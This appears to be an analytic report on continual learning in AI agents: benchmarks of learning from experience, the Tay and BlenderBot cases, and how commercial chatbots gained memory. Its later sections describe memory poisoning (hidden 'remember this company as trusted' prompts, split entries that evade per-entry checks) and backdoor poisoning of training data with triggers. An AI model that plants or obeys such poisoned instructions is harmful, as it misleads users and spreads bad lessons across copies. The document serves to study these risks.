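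When Codex saves a note about a customer's files, it changes its memory at inference time, without using gradients. Cursor's models change during post-training, through gradient updates to their weights. For pre-training, the survey cites a recipe that let models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learn new bodies of text with almost no loss of performance on the old text, by mixing in a small share of the old text. Progress at one of these stages may not help at another. For example, a better pre-training recipe won't help a bookkeeping agent that can't find the right line in its notes.

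Even forgetting may be more than one problem. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment in which part of a model's apparent loss was recoverable, because the model still had the ability but had stopped applying it to the task. In another experiment they describe, models of one to seven billion weights lost knowledge and reasoning ability as further training went on, and the larger models lost more. By contrast, *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and pretraining reduce the interference between old and new learning. Models of seven billion weights are too small to settle this for the systems that companies sell. On-policy training also tends to cause less forgetting than off-policy training.

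*Continual Learning Exam* instead ranks learners by how much they decide for themselves. It has five tiers, and to reach a tier an agent must also have every ability in the tiers below it.

| Tier | What the agent can do | Closest present system |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Learn by fixed rules that people set for what to keep, when to update and how to reuse it | Codex, with its standard memory and skill files |
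| T2 | Choose what to learn within a familiar family of tasks, then check and revise it | Claude Cowork, in part, when it selects what to retain |
| T3 | Adapt its way of learning to an unfamiliar field without a new procedure from people | None |
| T4 | Design and check its own investigations of a research problem that someone gives it | Machine-learning research agents do some of this work but lack T3 |
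| T5 | Choose which research problems to pursue | None |

The exam places both Codex and Claude Cowork at T1, with early signs of T2. The higher tiers are hard to assign. For example, the research agents in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) form hypotheses, edit and run code, and choose a final solution within a fixed budget, which resembles T4, but an agent can run a good experiment without retaining anything useful for the next one.

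A low-tier system can still be harmful. If a company trained one model every night on the work of a million bookkeeping agents, using rules its engineers had fixed in advance, the system would be at T1. It could still improve faster, and drift further, than an agent that made its own choices about a notes file.

### How much experience helps

A strong agent may do well on its fortieth task simply because it would have done well on the task anyway. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate learning from prior ability by running each agent twice, once with its history and once from a fresh start on every problem. They then calculate

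gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 remaining points, or 25%.

The tasks cover software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each contains a hidden pattern that the agent can find only by doing the work. In the database task, the agent answers forty questions about Amazon product reviews and can run up to fifteen exploratory queries for each. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere. An agent that learns this needs fewer queries, and its score is the share of queries it saves. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

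Among twelve combinations of model and software, the largest average gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest method, keeping the entire history in the context window. The same model gained 23.9% with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Dedicated memory systems did little or no better than the plain history. GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant, and 20.1% with the plain history. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, reached 8.6% and was the most expensive system to run, at $62.80.

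This result somewhat supports the case for long context, but the test favors that approach because its sequences contain only tens of problems, while a year of bookkeeping would contain thousands. Asawa and colleagues also did not test any method that changes the weights. All twelve combinations gained something, but a result for one model may not hold for another. *SCLATE* (2026), which introduces a platform for testing agents over days or weeks of simulated work, reports that models differ widely in how they use the same software and memory.

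Results varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Claude Code captured 65.1% of the available improvement in sales forecasting and 43.6% in the database task. In disease forecasting, the agent with the best overall gain learned almost nothing, and agents appeared to follow coincidental patterns in the data. Many also kept early mistakes after feedback had shown them to be wrong. An agent can thus learn well in one job and poorly in another, which is some evidence against the idea of a general ability that is either present or absent.

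*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to office work. More than fifty professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each made up of five connected assignments. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the later fixes that affect the team's chips, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the design's security and writes a notice for customers. It must satisfy every item on a checklist, about 27 on average, before it can move to the next assignment.

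Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 42.17% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each and 47.67% when a failed attempt brought general feedback and a second try. Across all seventeen configurations, the second try added a median of 5.33 percentage points. This gain doesn't measure the benefit of learning, because some agents would have passed on a second attempt without keeping anything for later. The exam's creators point out that isolating what agents retain would require another run with the agent's memory wiped before each task.

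The ladders allow a rough check of whether agents learn from earlier levels. With two attempts, the median configuration passed the first level of 62.5% of ladders and all five levels of 8.33%. An agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each level would finish about 9.5% of them (0.625⁵), so completion falls about as fast as it would if experience made no difference. The later levels have longer checklists, which could hide some learning. But agents probably get furthest on the easier ladders, which would make learning look better than it is.

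Neither of these tests includes OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Higher scores from newer systems wouldn't by themselves show better learning, because a more capable model can pass more levels without learning anything from them.

### Whether lessons carry over to new work

In most work, there is no guarantee that what an agent learns on one task will help with later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and language reasoning. The controlled sequences are designed so that partial solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier tasks are useful later, while the ordinary sequences offer no such guarantee. The paper compares ways of storing experience outside the weights, including one it introduces, which keeps past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable ones.

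On the controlled sequences, some memory designs learned new lessons clearly better than others. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for a final test, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. For example, a bookkeeping agent that has stored a rule about insurance may wrongly apply it to a software licence. Tests that guarantee a connection between tasks therefore probably overstate how much a working agent would gain from memory.

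Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, put notes and weight changes on one scale. They use puzzles in which the solver sees a grid and must turn it into another by a hidden rule. An agent can pay one point for an example of the rule, and loses a point for each wrong answer. A puzzle it never solves costs sixteen. Twenty-five puzzles return eight times each, after gaps and always with a new grid, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. The researchers then freeze the agent and test it on new grids for the same puzzles and on 100 puzzles it has never met. For each test they report the share of points saved:

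S = (cost with memory wiped − cost after learning) / cost with memory wiped.

A score of zero means that experience saved nothing.

Three agent programs, used as supplied, mostly failed to learn. The exception was GLM-5.3 Flash in the prime-agent program, which saved 0.25 on familiar puzzles. The model had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the program showed it only six notes at a time and chose them before receiving the next puzzle. As a result, the model received the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle returned. Simply storing the examples the agent had obtained and showing them again worked better.

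The researchers then told the agents how to learn, by writing a small program for each puzzle, checking it against the examples, storing it and running it when the puzzle returned. GLM's saving on familiar puzzles rose to 0.74. The saving for GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, was between 0.62 and 0.72 in the three agent programs. None of these agents saved a measurable amount on new puzzles, although the old and new puzzles share many of the same building blocks.

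The experiment also comes close to Patel's music lesson. GLM played through the puzzles and left more than a hundred notes and files for a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B. The notes saved Qwen at most 0.06 on familiar puzzles, or 0.34 when both models also had the researchers' instructions. On new puzzles they saved nothing measurable in either case. When the researchers instead trained Qwen's weights to imitate what GLM would do in positions Qwen had reached, the training saved 0.57 on familiar puzzles and 0.29 on new ones. The trained model solved about 50 of the 100 new puzzles, up from 18. Part of that gain came from learning to use the agent software, since the untrained model solved 31 without that software.

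Patel's example fits the weaker model fairly well, since notes helped that model less than training did, even when it had instructions for using them. It fits GLM less well, because GLM could use its own notes very effectively on repeated puzzles when it had good instructions. Only training the weights helped with new puzzles, as Knoche's argument would predict. But Lenton and colleagues trained just one small model, on the easiest of three sets of puzzles, and it had a stronger model to copy. Their attempts to train it by trial and reward, or from its own improved answers, didn't work. A leading model that learned from its customers' work would usually have no stronger model to copy.

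Pooling experience from two users with different puzzles raised the trained model's saving on new puzzles from 0.29 to 0.40. With four users, the saving was 0.39. The gain levelled off early even though each user brought 25 puzzles that the others didn't have, but four users are too few to predict what a million would add.

### Gains that come at each other's expense

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* gives the most direct evidence against the view that the parts of on-the-job learning rise together and are one ability measured in several ways. It compares eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, and changes only the kind of learning that the situation demands.

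In one experiment, the model had to update facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 while keeping others that stayed the same. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, did best on the changed facts. Over three rounds of updates, its score on them rose from 0.18 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Another method trains the model while holding it close to its own earlier behaviour. Its score on unchanged facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15, even though the method should have protected them. Training by trial and reward did best overall because it picked up new facts without a matching loss of old ones.

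The ranking of the methods reversed when the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next thirty days. Each report is weak evidence, so the model has to learn from many years of them. Training by trial and reward made the model less accurate because it reinforced lucky guesses. The method that had damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts improved to about 62% accuracy on later years' reports. A developer choosing between these methods for a bookkeeping agent would have to decide whether it matters more that the agent accepts a new tax rate quickly or that it doesn't conclude too soon that a supplier is dishonest.

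Asawa and colleagues found a similar tension in much larger models. They divided each agent's gain into stability (its advantage on the first problem after conditions change) and plasticity (its improvement as feedback arrives under the new conditions). Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well, while the same model with its full history adapted quickly. ACE showed almost no stability, so nearly all of its small gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

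These trade-offs don't always hold. In a fourth experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, agents carried out chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Both a written playbook and training on a stronger agent's work improved results for chains of every length. On three-step chains, the playbook raised success from 32.4% to 46.5%. Success still fell toward zero as the chains approached ten steps. The study used only small models, so a stronger model might avoid some of the conflicts between methods. Still, the study's conclusion that continual learning "is not a single capability" matches the pattern in the larger systems.

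### Fixing the weakest part

A threshold would appear in these tests as a gap, with most systems learning almost nothing and one learning a great deal. The twelve gains in *Continual Learning Bench* range from 6.2% to 25.4% without such a gap. The nearest thing to a threshold is the effect of the instructions in *Continual-ARC*, where the same advice saved Qwen 0.03 on familiar puzzles and GLM 0.74. With so few models, it is unclear whether the benefit appears suddenly at some level of ability or grows steadily with ability. Still, GLM improved because of a page of text, without a new model or any training, and a provider could send such a page to every agent overnight.

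That page was specific to the puzzles. Its advice was to write programs that transform grids, and an accountant, a nurse and a lawyer would each need different advice. A general instruction to save anything that might help later did much less. It had a measurable effect in only one of the three agent programs, where GPT-6 Luna saved 0.42. An advance of this kind would therefore come one profession at a time, unless a model learned to write the advice itself, which is roughly what T3 requires.

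Even if on-the-job learning has many parts, a single advance could matter a great deal, because the parts depend on one another. To benefit from a correction, an agent must record the right lesson, find it again and apply it properly. Suppose a bookkeeping agent records 95% of its lessons correctly and applies 90% of those it finds, but finds only 26%, roughly the rate at which GLM's notes reached the model. It then benefits from 0.95 × 0.26 × 0.90, or 22%, of its corrections. If better search raises the share it finds to 95%, the agent benefits from 81%. Improving search alone nearly quadruples the benefit because the agent was already good at recording and applying lessons.

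Some evidence suggests that agents do have weak components of this kind. *Continual Learning Exam* ran the same six models in two agent programs. With a second attempt allowed, the models passed an average of 28.17% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.75% in OpenClaw. This measures completed work more than learning, but it shows how much the surrounding software can limit a model's performance. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this point in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. They list ten desirable properties of an agent that learns throughout its working life, including long-term memory, useful transfer and the ability to keep learning. They accept that existing methods may fully achieve some of these separately, but know of no published test that shows all ten in one agent.

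The multiplication assumes that improving one part doesn't affect the others, but the trade-offs show that it often does. A bookkeeping agent that accepts corrections more readily will also accept more wrong ones. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, object that most reported gains come from improving an agent once against a fixed benchmark, which is not the setting that matters for deployed agents. Once a developer has fixed the weakest part, another part limits the benefit. In the example, even a perfect search would raise the benefit only from 81% to about 86%.

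The most plausible single advance would combine note-taking with training. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes agent memory as the fast half of a learning system that still lacks its slow half. The agent would note the accountant's correction on Monday, and later training on a month of such corrections would improve its general grasp of accounts. The training data could come from the working records of deployed agents. Lenton and colleagues expect development to go this way, with the harness becoming mainly a way to train the model inside it.

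The training itself is untested. In *Continual-ARC*, a model improved at unfamiliar work only by copying a better model, and methods that relied on its own results failed. A method that worked from ordinary successes and failures would let agents that already have memory files, search and tools apply what they learn to new tasks, which notes have so far not let them do. It would also have to preserve what the model already did well.

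## Microsoft's Tay and learning from untrusted users

An agent that trained on its everyday work would learn from customers, suppliers and strangers, and some of them would try to teach it something harmful. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew in less than a day. This matters for steps 2 and 3 of the argument, because a system that quickly sends each lesson to every copy will also spread the bad ones.

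### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft built Tay for research on casual conversation. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) describes Tay as software that wrote like a teenage girl for an audience of young adults, who could reach it through Twitter and other messaging services. According to its profile, Tay got smarter as people talked to it.

Tay began tweeting on Wednesday 23 March, and Microsoft shut it down early on Thursday, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016). The run lasted 16 hours, according to Gadget Hacks' *It Only Took Twitter 16 Hours to Make This Chatbot Racist*. eWeek reported that the account had more than 96,000 tweets by the end, which is about 100 a minute. The tweets included support for the Nazis, sexual remarks, and insults to women and Black people. Microsoft spent hours deleting the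 worst of them, but screenshots kept circulating.

Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" in a statement quoted by Spokane Public Radio (2016). On Friday Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised and promised not to bring Tay back until the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay made some posts about drugs, then repeated one sentence several times a second to more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft took it down again, according to an encyclopedia article in the AI Incident Database.

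### What Tay learned and what it repeated

Tay could have posted an offensive sentence in several ways. A user could have told it to repeat the sentence, which is not learning because it has no effect on what the bot tells the next person. Tay could have picked up a phrase in one conversation and reused it in another. Or Microsoft's software could have trained the underlying model on conversations as they happened, so that Tay began to compose such sentences itself.

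Much of Tay's worst output seems to have repeated what users told it. A news report in the AI Incident Database attributes many of the worst responses to a "repeat after me" function. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says Tay began by parroting users and later generated offensive posts of its own. Spokane Public Radio reported that Tay apparently had no block on words such as "Hitler", although Microsoft said it had built in plenty of filtering.

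Even an original post may not have come from live learning, because a model trained on internet text before its release could write one if a user steered the conversation that way. During its short run, Tay attacked feminists but also told one user that it now loved feminism, a post that appears in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. A bot that followed each user's lead would post both, but so would one whose learned opinions kept changing. The website also promised a more "personalized" experience, which suggests that at least some of what Tay learned was specific to individual users and would not have affected its conversations with anyone else.

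Microsoft could have settled the question by sending the same harmless messages from new accounts at the start and end of the run. It published no such comparison and little about how Tay worked, so the usual lesson, that the public corrupted Tay within hours because it was learning from them, is plausible but unproven. The case better supports the more modest conclusions that strangers will attack a public system as soon as they can reach it, in ways its developer hasn't foreseen, and that a developer will withdraw a product very quickly when it fails in public.

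### Meta's helpers and trolls

In August 2022, six years after Tay, Meta tried a slower kind of learning with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights that it released to adults in the United States. The full title of the technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), describes an agent that "continually" learns, but a footnote to the title explains that Meta would train it in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". The report mentions Tay as an example of what hostile users can do.

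Within days of its release, BlenderBot 3 was expressing doubt that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and repeating stereotypes about Jews, as Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*. Fortune (2022) compared it with Tay. Yet BlenderBot 3 had learned nothing from the public since its release, so bad remarks soon after a launch are weak evidence that users taught a chatbot to make them. Such remarks were also rare. According to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had given feedback on 260,000 messages and marked 0.11% of them, fewer than 300, as inappropriate.

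Meta meant to train on these conversations, so it needed a way to learn from helpful users without learning from adversarial ones. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a small model that classified messages as safe or unsafe. They gave it 200 labelled messages from simulated users, who each supplied about ten. "Helpers" labelled every message correctly, while "trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

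One filter judged each message separately. The researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and had it predict the labels in the part it hadn't seen. They discarded any message whose label differed from the prediction. A second filter discarded everything from any user whose labels differed from the predictions above a certain rate. A third combined the two methods. The table gives the error rate of the final model, including a test with "gaslight trolls", who sent only unsafe messages in language that was hard to recognise as unsafe, and labelled them all safe.

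| Filter | Helpers only | Half trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| By message | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| By user and message | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls, because people who mislabel one message tend to mislabel others. Against gaslight trolls, none of the six methods Ju and colleagues tried did better than no filter, and most did worse. Such a filter relies on a model's own judgment, so it has trouble with abuse the model can't recognise.

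The filters also threw away some good data, which is why the error rate rises slightly in the column without trolls. This could be a serious problem for a working agent, because the lessons that a filter is most likely to reject for disagreeing with the rest include some that the fleet most needs. If a tax rule changes and only one accountant has noticed, her corrections will contradict everybody else's, and the filter will treat her as a troll.

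Meta's team then tried the approach on real conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 353,000 conversations, in which about 30% of participants were hostile or abusive. In a smaller version of the chatbot, training on everything users had written lowered an automatic quality score from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training on the bot's own messages, after another model had sorted them into good and bad, raised the score to 90.4%. But the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Adding examples written to teach safe replies raised that share to 99.6%. In the full-sized model, human judges rated 94.4% of responses good, up from 85.3%.

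So Meta did get a better chatbot from untrusted users, but it needed other people's help. A sorting model trained on the public's ratings was right 80.7% of the time, and discarding suspicious users raised this to only 82.0%. Training on paid workers' ratings gave 88.8% with about a quarter as many examples. The comparison favours the paid workers, because the test used messages on which three paid annotators agreed. Still, careful checking took money and time. Meta published these results in June 2023, ten months after the launch, using conversations that ended in November 2022. A company under commercial pressure could go faster, but each check it kept would delay the immediate upgrade in step 2.

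### Poisoned memories

Assistants that store notes about their users have made a different attack possible, called memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful content in what the agent retains. The attacker doesn't need to wait for a developer to train on the content, because the agent reads it back in a later session and treats it as the user's own instruction or an established fact.

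Ordinary businesses were already trying this by early 2026. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies, mostly behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button produced the summary, but it also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and by the time of its report some methods that had worked earlier had stopped working. Users can usually view and delete what an assistant has stored about them, but they are unlikely to look unless they suspect a problem.

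Agents can also pick up bad material without any action by their users. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) discusses attacks in which an agent reads a corrupted web page during normal work and saves part of it. The bookkeeping agent might read a supplier's invoice in March, store a false note about which payments need approval, and act on it in May. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that neither storing the content nor acting on it need look unusual at the time. One attack in the survey placed its content in an agent's memory in 98.2% of attempts, but such an attack causes harm only if the agent later retrieves the content and acts on it.

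*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) followed poisoned content through all these stages. It tested five memory systems on 155 long sequences of work, each spread over several sessions. All five were vulnerable, but the effect on the agent's later behaviour varied substantially between them, so the design of a memory system matters.

*MemPoison* (2026) found that the obvious defence, checking each memory before the agent saves it, became much weaker when the attack was subtler than a plainly corrupted entry. Some attacks spread the harm over several entries. For example, one note might record that a supplier is reliable, and another that reliable suppliers need no approval. A checker that reads them one at a time may accept both. Other attacks use entries that have no effect until a particular situation arises. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found that defences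 against malicious instructions in an agent's input only partly protected against memory poisoning.

An attacker must succeed a thousand times to reach a thousand firms whose agents have separate memories, but one success could be enough if the agents share a store like the one Tablan and colleagues built. Agents that exchange skills carry a similar risk.

### From one user to every copy

When a million agents pool what they learn in the same weights, a hostile user's contribution is a tiny part of each day's learning, but that may not dilute it enough to make it harmless. The best evidence comes from a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in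 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text did not protect them, even though the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The researchers found the same pattern when they gave finished models further training. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and without the trigger it behaved normally. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

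If each agent in a fleet of a million supplied one training example a night, 250 examples would be one in 4,000 of that night's total, and a single firm with 250 agents could provide them all. However, the figure of 250 comes from training models from scratch with a simple backdoor behaviour, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the later training that makes a model safe and useful. They did find that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

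An attacker might not even need to write the training examples. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied models with seven billion weights that learn from users' approval or disapproval of their answers. With a few hundred interactions, one ordinary user could make the model give everyone false facts, invented financial news or insecure code. When the researchers placed 200 bad examples directly among 2,000, the model preferred the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open ones, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The 97% and 93% figures are an upper limit, because an ordinary user has less control over the training examples. One user would rarely supply a tenth of a large service's feedback, but the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of bad examples may matter more than their share.

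The same responsiveness makes live learning useful. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes an experiment in which an eight-billion-parameter model updated itself over 1,500 interactions, while the researchers introduced a new preference every 500. The model learned each preference without losing the earlier ones. In another test, it reversed a learned preference when the user's wishes changed. A model that personalises itself this quickly could serve an honest user well, and its mistakes could be corrected. But if it shared its updates with every other copy, a dishonest user could exploit that speed.

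In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel asks how a company that pools lessons would stop users from planting backdoors in the main model. The closest he comes to an answer is a comparison with children, whose parents hope that good sense and basic values will protect them from bad ideas. Anthropic gives a more practical reason for hope, calling poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the bad examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. But that advantage depends on having time to inspect them, and a company that updates every agent overnight has only a few hours, far less than one that trains for months and tests for weeks.

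A company will therefore struggle to both pool lessons quickly and inspect them thoroughly. The sudden jump in step 4 is less likely if companies choose inspection, and a widespread failure is more likely if they don't. Tay suggests that fear of embarrassment would push them toward inspection. But if Patel is right that a company would lose months of lessons by delaying its release, competition would push them toward fast pooling.

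### Whether anyone would notice

Microsoft quickly discovered the problem with Tay because the posts were crude and public, and thousands of people were looking for them. A poisoned bookkeeping agent would be harder to catch because it would work in private and do most of its work correctly.

If a bad update makes the agent mishandle one bill in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 randomly chosen bills has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If the fault appears only with one supplier's bills, and the test includes none of them, the chance is zero. Souly and colleagues' backdoors were hidden in this way, since the models behaved normally until the trigger appeared.

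A large fleet gives more chances to discover a fault. If it handles a million bills a day, it will mishandle a hundred of them, and some customers will complain. But each firm would see one odd payment and might reasonably assume it was an ordinary mistake. The provider would recognise a pattern only if it collected the complaints and compared them, so it would have to pool reports of failure as efficiently as it pooled lessons. A bias toward one company's products might produce no complaints, because a customer who receives a plausible recommendation has no reason to think it was wrong.

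The provider would also discover the attack late, when the damage might be difficult to repair. Even after deleting a bad note from every copy, it would have to find the payments that agents had made because of the note. If the lesson was in the weights, the surest remedy would be to restore a checkpoint from before the attack. The provider would have to work out when the attack began, and going back from June to March, for example, would erase everything useful that the fleet had learned in between. Microsoft could switch off Tay with little disruption because nobody depended on it for work such as accounting.

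## How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were given memory in stages

In February 2024, almost eight years after Tay, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT remember some of what users told it across conversations. It kept each user's notes separate, so one user could not use them to teach the chatbot to insult others. Google and Anthropic followed with their own versions. The three companies' announcements up to December 2026 show how one form of on-the-job learning reached the public, and they can be used to test Patel's claim that people will get plenty of warning before AI learns as well as a person does.

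### Notes that the model reads back

For ChatGPT's first memory, OpenAI gave the model a tool called "bio", to which it could send any sentence worth keeping. The software then placed those sentences in the context window of every later conversation. The software developer Willison, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found this out by prompting the model to show its instructions. The model's weights did not change, but an accountant who had told ChatGPT how her firm treats annual premiums would not need to repeat it the next day.

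Later versions relied less on the user to say what to remember. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming, which reads a user's past conversations and writes down what seems useful. The June 2026 version also revises old entries. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there.

Anthropic started with search in August 2025, when some paying customers could first ask Claude to find an earlier chat and bring the relevant passages into the current one. In BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*, a company spokesperson distinguished this from persistent memory, because Claude searched only on request and built no profile of the user. A month later Anthropic added persistent memory, at first as a summary of the user's chats that the software rewrote every 24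 hours. In July 2026 it replaced the summary with separate entries, which Claude updates during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, if a user mentions a new deadline in one chat, Claude will take it into account in the next.

These systems give a model more information about its user. In OpenAI's example, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT produced a shopping checklist that covered many makes of camera. With memory, it named a part that fitted the user's camera and waterproof housing. Memory gave the model information about the user's equipment but did not add to its knowledge of photography.

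OpenAI judges its memory on whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows the user's preferences and notices that time has passed. A bookkeeping agent with such a memory would stop asking what date the firm's tax year ends. It would be no better at recognising a forged invoice, unless somebody had written down the signs that exposed the last one. The puzzle experiments in *Continual-ARC* suggest the same limit, since notes did not measurably help with new puzzles.

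A summary can also leave out the part of a lesson that matters. Patel complained in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that Claude Code would often undo an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because it had compressed their session into a summary that left out the reason for the improvement.

Memory stored as text has the advantage that users can move it. In March 2026 Google began letting people import memories into Gemini from other companies' products, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). The user pastes a prompt into the old assistant, which writes a summary, and then copies the summary into Gemini. Patel expects continual learning to tie customers to one developer, because changing models would be like firing an employee who has spent months getting to know the business. This argument is weaker while most of what the model has learned fits in a file, and would be stronger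 if the lessons were in the weights, which a customer could not copy into a competitor's model.

### Who got it, and who waited

| Date | Product | What it retained | Who got it first, and who waited | What users could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | ChatGPT | Saved facts | A small share of free and Plus users; Team and Enterprise customers had it by September | Read or delete each note; switch memory off |
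| November 2024 | Gemini | Saved facts | Paying users, in English; other personal accounts from March 2025 | Read, edit or delete each fact |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT | Details from past chats | Plus and Pro users outside much of Europe; free users got a lighter version in June | Switch it off; ask what it remembers |
| August 2025 | Gemini | Details from past chats, gathered automatically | Users of one model in selected countries; free users outside Europe from February 2026 | Switch it off; delete chats |
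| September 2025 | Claude | A daily summary of chats, with separate memory for each project | Team customers, then Enterprise; individual subscribers from October and free users from March 2026 | Read or edit the summary; switch it off |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT | A summary that the software keeps up to date | Plus and Pro users in the US; other countries and free users over the following weeks | Read or correct the summary; switch it off |
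| August 2026 | Claude | Topic files shared by chat and the Cowork agent | Cloud sessions only; business customers had to switch it on | Read, edit or delete each file |

Some of the delay was due to cost. In 2025 OpenAI could not afford to give free users the full memory system, so it gave them a version with only short-term continuity. By June 2026 it had cut the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth. Some of the rest was due to regulation. When ChatGPT began to draw on past chats, OpenAI left out the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area because the feature needed further regulatory reviews, according to *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Memory for More Personalized Conversations*. Europe also had to wait when Google extended Gemini's memory to free users elsewhere, as 9to5Google (2026) reported.

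Google gradually gave Gemini's memory more sources and made it available to more users. In February 2025 it let paying users ask Gemini to look back at an earlier chat. The next month, Google's *Release updates* (2025) announced an experiment that let Gemini use a person's search history, with permission. Since January 2026, paying users in the US have been able to connect Gmail, Photos and YouTube as well, though these connections are off by default. By June, Gemini's voice mode could also draw on past chats, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

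Anthropic gave memory to its chatbot long before its office agent. Claude Cowork, which can carry out whole tasks such as preparing a budget, appeared in January 2026 but could not use Claude's memory until 25 August. By then Claude could also send email and change files in Microsoft's office software, if a company's administrator had approved it, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). In 2025 a wrong note in memory could spoil a chatbot's answer, and by the autumn of 2026 it could also affect a message that an agent sent to a supplier.

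The first version of each company's memory took months to spread. Claude's took almost six months to get from the first Team customers to free users. Replacing an existing version was quicker. After Anthropic introduced separate entries on 10 July 2026, it moved most users across and gave them until 9 September to export their old summaries, though some Enterprise customers stayed on the older system. OpenAI expected its June 2026 version to reach free users within weeks. Once a developer has built the storage and settings page and obtained legal approvals, a better method can reuse them. The slow introduction of memory is therefore a poor guide to step 2 of the argument, which concerns how quickly an improvement would reach agents that already have memory.

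### What people could read and delete

Memory became more automatic over these years, but it did not always become harder to inspect. Claude's memory changed from one summary to a list of short files that a user can open individually. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company that has changed its name. After the user corrects one file, Claude uses the new name in every later conversation. Claude leaves health, religion and politics out of its memory unless the user asks it to remember them, and it never stores certain details, such as government identity numbers.

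In 2024, ChatGPT users could see a list of every saved note. Users of the newer system see a summary, which may omit some of what the model can draw on, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. An option labelled "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up, but it doesn't delete the source. To remove a fact completely, the user may have to delete the saved note, the chat in which it first appeared, and any file or connected app that contains it.

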